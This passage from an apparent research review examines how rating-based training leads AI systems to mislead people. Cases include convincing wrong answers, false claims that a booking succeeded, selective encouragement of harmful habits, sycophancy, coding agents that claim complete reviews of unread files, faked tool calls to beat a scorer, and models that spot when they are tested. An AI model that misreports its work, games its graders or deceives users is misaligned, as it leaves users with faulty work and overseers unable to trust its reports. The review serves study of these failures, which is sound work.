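In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested small models on two tasks. In the first, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The 35 raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for algorithmic puzzles. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

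The researchers determined which outputs were correct by relying on readers with no time limit for the passages and on an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One was fit to people's judgments of arguments on this task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

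| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from more convincing mistakes. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

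Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Raters used the full three minutes per question with both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate also rose for at least 71% of raters in each case, so a few gullible people weren't responsible.

If the true value V is only correctness, these models don't exploit raters in the sense used in the first section, because correctness stayed about the same. But a wrong answer usually does more harm when people believe it, so a rater who later learned the truth might well say that V had fallen.

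### What misled the raters

Before training, the question-answering model's mistakes were often easy to spot. It invented evidence that made no sense, or argued for one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more plausible and in one case included detailed economic statistics. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and kept to one line of argument. Someone with three minutes can check whether an argument is coherent more easily than whether the passage supports it.

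The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that could still pass the three to five tests a rater typically tried, whereas incorrect programs from the original model usually failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied on their tests instead of following the logic. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the rater even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and did not fool the rater.

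Raters often looked first for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, which is a real improvement, but this also removed a sign that raters had used to recognise bad programs.

To check whether the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters also accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. In the question-answering task, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the arguments remained unconvincing and many raters said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at the change in approval would therefore have preferred training on the imperfect reward, even though it barely improved accuracy.

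### A replication with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may explain much of this result. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so the researchers examined the code.

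They found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not all of the difference from the original result.

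Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human evaluators work with it too. This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that can't check the passage, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. A language model that can't see the relevant part of the story can't work out the answer from it, so training can only make its answers more convincing.

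The raters' verdicts still count as evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model or test the task-specific reward. The programming experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The original experiment shows that people can become worse judges of a model after RLHF, but it's a poor guide to how often that happens when the model has what it needs to answer correctly. No one seems to have published a repeat of the human study with a current model.

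### Confident answers hide errors

A confident tone is one of the simplest features that can distract a rater from mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer either cautiously or assertively. Paid crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

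| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the differences between styles in their column could be due to chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis, so they were not independent judges. But for the assertive answers, the gap between the two groups is too large to be chance, and it is much smaller for the cautious ones. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

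In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked some people to rate answers overall and others to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had much less effect. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

This suggests that training on such ratings could make models more assertive than their accuracy justifies. Hosking and colleagues found weak evidence of this in Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. However, the models differed in other ways too, so RLHF may not be the reason.

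### Ratings that come too early

A user who rates an answer immediately can't yet know how well it will serve them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training for immediate satisfaction changed a shopping assistant built on a small Llama model. Customers asked for a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed in 20.9% of cases before training, and 84.5% after, that the cheapest product had it. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

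The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it still had the relevant information, but its claims to customers had become less dependent on that information. A pleased customer would discover the problem only after buying the product, so a rating given then would be more informative.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in a travel-booking assistant trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see this and gave their ratings before they could find out that they had no ticket. They tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried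 on as if it had never tried to book.

In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when these susceptible users made up 2% of the total, training produced a chatbot that encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify susceptible users from descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions did not call them gullible. This selective behaviour is easy to miss. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

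Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success. But the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

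Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and had no real users, so we can't infer from their results how common such behaviour is. But training can produce it easily. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all the scenarios.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

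According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic tests looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

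This account can't establish exactly what caused the flattery, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. But it does show a weakness in the release process. OpenAI used user approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether to release it. If users like flattery, both steps favour a flattering model, so checking user approval before release can't catch flattery learned in training.

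More recent data also suggest that users may approve of an answer before its harms become clear. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example because Claude wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was below average in conversations with signs that the user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. For instance, some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and said the words did not sound like them.

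This fits the idea that people like such help at first and regret it later. However, Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings at two times. If they identified some of the harm by the user's regret, the worse ratings for those conversations are also unsurprising.

### A chatbot that says goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) came closer to training a model on endings in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart reactions that people gave to individual messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and users often gave one to close a conversation warmly. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot with real users, on at least a million prompts each.

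| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells.

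The chatbot overused a good ending, as the cleaning robot did when it stood aside for all ten steps. Users had given hearts to farewells at the end of conversations, but the chatbot also said goodbye when the conversation wasn't over. The reward model for hearts received up to ten earlier turns as input, which contained some of the information needed to tell a timely farewell from an early one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

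The version with the larger weight seems to meet the definition of exploitation, because hearts rose while helpfulness fell. But the helpfulness score came from another reward model, fitted to the judgments of paid annotators, and may not match what users would say on reflection. Hearts also carry some useful information, since users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

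### Features, timing and endings

The results from Wen and colleagues and from Hosking and colleagues are evidence of a salience heuristic. They concern features of a single answer, such as a coherent argument, a passed test or a confident tone. But a confident tone can run through an entire answer, so it is not a peak in the peak-end rule's sense.

The shopping and booking experiments, OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback, and perhaps the data on Claude concern when someone gives a rating. A rating given too early leaves out what happens afterwards. This problem is easy to confuse with an ending heuristic, which leads raters to neglect what happened before the ending. Waiting longer can help with the first problem but make the second worse, because the early steps will be even harder to remember.

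The therapy experiment did not test the effect of peaks or endings. Each conversation had a single reply, and the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with them.

Only the heart reactions are clearly connected to how conversations end, and even they don't show that users judged a whole conversation by its last message. People may give a heart to a farewell out of politeness. None of these studies scored the early, middle and late parts of long tasks separately before and after training, so they can't show whether training improved the end of a task while making the middle worse. Coding agents would be better for testing this, because they can work for hours before a user reads their final report.

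## What happens to the work when only its ending is judged?

If a judge looks only at the ending, the work behind it can be wrong or missing without lowering the score. In one experiment with maths problems, a model trained only on right answers often reached them through wrong steps. Coding agents often tell users that they have reviewed files they never opened. It is less clear whether training on endings causes these false reports, because researchers have mostly tested finished agents rather than the training that produced them.

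### Right answers from wrong steps

Anyone with an answer key can check the final answer of a worked maths solution, but checking the steps before it takes longer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and compared feedback on only the final answer (outcome-based) with feedback on every step (process-based).

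For the outcome-based version, the researchers had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on the ones that ended with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. They then had each trained model attempt each new problem 96 times, and either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one.

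They trained two such reward models. The answer-based model predicts after each step whether the solution will reach the right answer. The step-based model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, which it learned from human checkers. To measure hidden mistakes, checkers also reviewed 200 correctly answered problems for each combination in the table.

| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
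|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Answer-based reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-based reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-based reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from the answer-based reward model | Answer-based reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

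The models in the first two rows got almost the same share of answers wrong, but about 15% of all solutions from the one trained on right answers had a right answer and a wrong step, compared with about 9% for the other model. The checkers often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The figures in the last column are 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only the mistakes that both checkers marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% if we count those that either checker marked.

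One of the hidden mistakes is in a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right total for two days. A grader with an answer key would give this full marks, but a student learning from it would be confused.

These results suggest that rewarding right answers leaves in place mistakes that feedback on steps would remove. They don't prove that it made the reasoning worse, because Uesato and colleagues didn't report how often the model made hidden mistakes before training. In the closest test, they took the model that had imitated human solutions and trained it further on right answers. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while hidden mistakes rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, and that rise could easily be due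 to chance.

The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. The answer-based reward model was trained without labels for individual steps, yet its predictions matched the human checkers' verdicts on steps 85% of the time and matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. Training on this reward model's scores instead of on right answers cut hidden mistakes from 12.4% to 5.5%.

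A reward model fitted only to endings can learn to value good work if good work usually leads to good endings. This is generally true in maths, where a wrong step tends to produce a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect good work and good endings to diverge more in other fields. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might earn more reward by manipulating them than by helping them.

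Current models make far fewer mistakes on school maths than the 2022 models did, so the percentages are out of date. But the reason for the gap still holds. A grader who checks only the answer gives the same mark to sound and unsound reasoning.

### When the answer is enough

Rewarding outcomes is sometimes the better choice. It needs only a few tokens of human-written text per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. It also works where people can measure a good result but don't know the best way to reach it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A developer can reward a layout for low power use and small area, but judging each design decision would require an expert. They recommend outcome-based feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise.

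Completeness is the harder condition to meet. In a calculation, the right number may be all that matters, but someone asking a factual question may also need to see sources before relying on the answer. A security audit ends with a list of problems, and a short list could mean that the code is safe or that the auditor stopped early.

Process-based feedback may also remove a reason to manipulate the judge. If an assistant's reward is the user's overall satisfaction, it can increase that reward by steering the user towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action on its merits, later changes in the user's wishes don't affect the reward for that action. Uesato and colleagues say this argument still needs testing. It also depends on how people rate the actions, since a rater who approves of a step because of its result is still judging by the outcome.

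### Reports on files that no agent opened

A coding agent's final message, unlike the last line of a maths solution, also describes the work that came before it. A user who reads only this message may believe they have checked the process, when they have only read the agent's account of it.

In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and repair. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

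This is one user's secondhand story. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such things happen. In its test, OverclaimBench, agents get a folder of files to review and must write a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 files of mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on a software team's 519 planning documents.

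The researchers hid between one and four defects in each folder, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. They broke no tools and withheld no files, and every folder fit within the amount of text each model could handle at once. In the prompts, the researchers also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

An agent overclaims if its final report describes work that its own record shows it did not do. This definition requires no guess about the agent's intentions. Smyth and colleagues recorded all the output from the agents' tools and counted a file as touched if that output included at least one line found only in that file. Another language model then compared each report with the list of touched files and classified what the report claimed.

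They tested twelve models, with 20 runs per scenario. One model refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

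Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the unread files. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The standard for counting a file as touched was lenient, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file covered less than half of the lines. False claims were about as common when an agent had read less than a tenth of the material as when it had read almost all of it, so they did not come mainly from agents that had overlooked a file or two.

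The last column of the table shows why this matters to the user, but the false claim doesn't itself cause an agent to miss defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more than those that overclaimed, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. But a user who knows about a gap can have someone check the remaining files, which they would have no reason to do if they believed the review was complete.

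Some agents also missed defects that they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. In these runs it reported that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version on the page. Counting opened files can't detect this kind of false report.

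The percentages apply to demanding tasks, not to coding agents in general. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and scattered the evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. As evidence from ordinary use, they cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, where inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure is not the share of all sessions that contained an inaccurate report.

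### Does dividing the work help?

Some coding agents can start other agents, called subagents, and give each one part of a task. This could make a long review less tedious for any one agent. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
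| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, but the reviews that remained incomplete were more likely to mislead. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, so a user who required subagents would be misled less often. But admissions of incompleteness also fell, from 66 to 12, so an incomplete review written with subagents rarely came with a warning.

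One possible reason is that the main agent relies on its subagents' reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Another is that subagents close the large, obvious gaps, and the main agent misses the small ones that remain. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and for some models the comparison rests on very few runs. Opus 5, for example, produced only six incomplete reviews with subagents.

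In the runs without subagents, the prompt told the agent to do all of the work itself. Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models had also worked alone in the main test, because they never chose to delegate. They touched every file in 120 of 400 runs there, and in 189 of 400 with the new instruction. If the instruction caused the increase, these models could have reviewed more thoroughly in the main test. But Smyth and colleagues ran the two experiments separately and did not set out to test this instruction, so something else may have changed between them.

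### Seeking apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt describes the same pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The evidence comes mostly from Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, said they had finished, and played down problems. Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, which means behaving as if the aim were to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims.

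When asked, for example, to reproduce a published finding and run further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. It tended to skip the parts that were hardest to do and hardest to check. Its final message would contain a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks. When it did mention a gap, it often did so in a limitations section, worded so that the reader wouldn't realise it had simply left out part of the task.

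Such a report is a good example of exploiting salience because it may contain no false sentence, yet the reader notices the ticks and passes over the limitations. OverclaimBench would not catch it either, because it counts a report that discloses its gaps as an admission.

Other AI systems can be misled in the same way. When Greenblatt had separate copies of the model review the work, their ratings sometimes had surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less (lower V) but looked better (higher S).

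When Greenblatt asked the models whether they had followed the instructions in full, they usually admitted the gap at once. So they could work out that the task was unfinished, but this doesn't show that they considered this while writing the report. Greenblatt doubts that the models pursue apparent success as a single, deliberate goal, and thinks they more likely have a jumble of habits that did well in training.

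Greenblatt thinks the main cause is probably poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. If graders penalise a visible failure more than a missing part, a model scores better by skipping whatever it might get wrong and not mentioning the omission. Greenblatt inferred this from the models' behaviour, without access to their training. The models' tasks were also unusually hard, and Greenblatt says people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see much less of this behaviour. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expects something similar to persist where even experts disagree about whether the work is good.

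A false report is tempting because it takes much less effort than the work it describes. The planning documents in OverclaimBench contain about 133,000 tokens, while a sentence claiming to have read them all takes perhaps twenty. In the ten-step model, the agent had a fixed budget and gained nothing by saving any of it, so when staging took this little effort, almost all of the budget went to real work elsewhere. If training also rewards finishing quickly, the agent has a reason to skip the documents as well as a reason to claim that it read them.

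Developers have reasons to reward short runs. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had favoured long answers because they looked thorough, and that developers then pushed models to be concise because long answers cost more. Models pushed too far did less than users had asked. A director at the chip company AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Pressure to save effort could explain why an agent skips files, but not why it would then say it had read them.

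### Gaming the grader or learning the wrong goal

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false reports. One is specification gaming, which means satisfying the measure of success without achieving the intended goal. Graders who see only a final report may prefer one that claims a complete review to one that admits a gap. Training would then reward overclaiming and punish honesty. Smyth and colleagues support this with earlier findings on human raters, including Wen and colleagues' findings on convincing wrong answers.

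They also describe how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Agents can therefore falsify the record of their work as well as the summary, although these agents were trying to beat a test, while the ones in OverclaimBench were reviewing files.

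The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and differs from it only later. Suppose the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported. Even a perfect grader would then give the same rewards to a model that had learned to finish tasks and to one that had learned to announce that it had finished. The two models would behave differently only when a user assigned a task so long that doing the work took a lot of effort.

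These explanations call for different remedies. If training tasks never separated real completion from claimed completion, the developer should add long, tedious tasks where the two can differ. But if the graders can't see whether the agent did the work, such tasks would give the agent more chances to be rewarded for false reports. The developer would first have to give the graders a record of what the agent did, which some automated judges already receive.

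Giving one reward to a whole run could contribute to overclaiming, because a high reward reinforces everything the agent did in the run, including any false claim that nobody checked. Smyth and colleagues note that this doesn't favour overclaiming by itself. It would do so only if runs with unfinished work but successful-looking reports earned high rewards.

The OverclaimBench study didn't test any of these causes. The researchers had no access to the models' training and didn't compare any model before and after it. They didn't ask people to rate the reports, so their results can't show that overclaiming earns higher ratings. They also didn't report whether the unread files came early, late or in the middle of the review. The study is good evidence that the work suffers while the ending looks complete, but it doesn't show whether judges who favour endings are the reason.

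### OpenAI's explanation and its fix

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its August 2025 system card on GPT-5's safety tests, attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the most direct statement about a cause. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because OpenAI can see how it trained its models, but it is still an explanation after the fact, not a controlled comparison.

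To reduce the problem, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Nolan reports that OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that didn't exist.

The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after this change. They still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because nobody has published results for o3 on the same test, and the rates might have been higher without the fix. The fix may also have solved a different problem, since a model can learn to admit that it couldn't do an impossible task without learning to admit that it didn't do a tedious one.

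*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a related weakness in two tests, where the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI also reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

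In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the models knew about these obstacles. Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores on the other tests are a bad sign, because tests become more misleading over time while the challenge grows. The system card partly supports this worry, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use, any measured rate of omission would be too low.

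Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that some early testers of the new models complained of tasks ending prematurely, among other problems. OpenAI believes some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. The complaints don't show whether the models also reported those tasks as finished.

The success of the added instructions suggests that the models can report obstacles but often don't unless told to. Asking for honesty is not always enough, though. The OverclaimBench prompts asked agents to explain the scope of their reviews, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The instructions in Codex may work better because they are more specific, or because mentioning one missing file is easier than keeping track of hundreds of unread ones.

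### Why are some runs honest?

Agents in OverclaimBench touched every file in 366 runs and admitted to a gap in another 152, so 45% of runs were honest. That share may seem surprisingly high if training on endings teaches agents to overclaim. The same models, with the same training, also produced the misleading runs.

The thorough runs are only weak evidence against the theory. A grader who reads only the report gives full marks both to a complete review and to a false claim of one, so training on these grades discourages thoroughness only if it also rewards saving effort.

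The admissions are a better objection, because a grader who prefers reports of complete work should mark them down. Their frequency suggests that any pressure to hide gaps was not overwhelming, or that other parts of training, such as OpenAI's rewards for admitting failure, worked against it. Even a weak pressure could do a lot of harm, since misleading reports outnumbered admissions four to one.

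But if the theory is consistent with almost any mixture of honest and misleading runs, then the mixture is not evidence for it either. A language model might overclaim before anyone trains it on ratings, because people often write that they have reviewed everything and the model has learned to imitate them. More specifically, the theory predicts that overclaiming should increase during training, and by more when graders see only the final report.

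The software a model runs in may also affect what it discloses. In Smyth and colleagues' main test, seven models from four developers ran in Claude Code. When these models left files unread, they failed to mention it in 0% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. For the five models that ran in other software, the range was 30% to 66%. The Claude Code models more often made an explicit statement, whether true or false. No model ran in more than one program, so differences between the models could explain the gap. But coding software gives the model its own instructions, and OpenAI's experience with Codex shows that such instructions can change what an agent discloses without further training.

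## How do politicians behave under voters who judge by the ending?

Politicians seem to exploit voters who judge by the ending less than one might expect. Some governments spend slightly more before elections, but reviewers disagree about whether even this small effect is real. The case offers evidence that studies of coding agents lack, because researchers have measured the ending heuristic in voters and politicians have had decades to respond to it.

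### Voters mean to judge the whole term

In American presidential elections, the economy of the election year affects the result far more than total growth over the four-year term. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, examined whether this is because voters forget the earlier years or because they consider the latest year more informative. They tested both explanations in more than two dozen surveys and experiments and came to favour a third, according to Maclay (2014) in *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns*.

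Voters don't seem to know that they focus on the election year. When asked, people said they weighed all four years about equally, with only a little extra weight on recent ones (Lenz 2014, *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*).

When voters judge the economy over a presidential term, they seem to give the present more weight than the previous year. In a poll that YouGov (2012) published, Lenz had people rate the economy on a four-point scale for 2009, 2010, 2011, "these days" and the whole period since 2008. With the other ratings held constant, people who rated the present one point higher rated the whole period 0.44 points higher. For 2011, the figure was 0.15. The pattern held when Lenz took account of party and approval of President Obama. Still, some people may have taken "these days" to include much of the term, and a good opinion of the whole term could have improved their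 rating of the present.

The experiments avoid most of these problems. Healy and Lenz showed people graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and asked them to evaluate the economy under that president. Party loyalty couldn't influence the answers much, and nobody had to remember years of news. People still gave extra weight to the last year, but this extra weight disappeared when they also saw total growth over the term.

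Healy and Lenz conclude that voters want to judge total growth, but the news rarely reports it, so they unknowingly use recent growth as an easier substitute.

Changing the units also reduced the bias. *How Voter Shortsightedness Skews Elections* (sciencehabit, 2014) quotes a news report on an experiment in which people judged hypothetical governments accurately from yearly incomes, but showed the bias when they saw the same record as growth rates. When income rises steadily from $32,400 to $33,100 to $33,800, its growth rate slips from 2.2% to 2.1%.

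This may not have stopped anyone from judging by the ending. The last income figure includes all the earlier growth, so if two governments start from the same income, a voter who compares only the last figures will still pick the one with more total growth.

### Two complications

Graphs can themselves bias people toward rising records. In *Meaning Beyond Numbers*, Andrews, Curl and Prior (2025) showed a national sample of Americans graphs that each plotted two four-year economic records, one flat and one rising, and asked which economy was better. After each answer, they raised or lowered the flat record to find the point where the person liked both equally. On average, the flat record needed 80% more income growth than the rising one to be liked equally. For a fifth of people, it needed at least three times as much.

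These people had both records in front of them, so forgetting can't be the reason. They may have liked the high ending, the improvement, or just a line that goes up. People can favor a rising line even when they don't want what it represents. In another of the team's surveys, from April 2021, more than half of the respondents wanted everyone willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine to have it right away. Yet even these respondents tended to prefer graphs in which weekly doses started low and rose, which meant a slower rollout.

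Voters may also be less short-sighted than Healy and Lenz suggest. In a March 2012 survey of 1,044 Americans, Hellwig and Marinova (*When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, 2016) randomly assigned people to assess how the economy had changed either over the past year or since Obama took office. Neither assessment was consistently more closely related to how people intended to vote.

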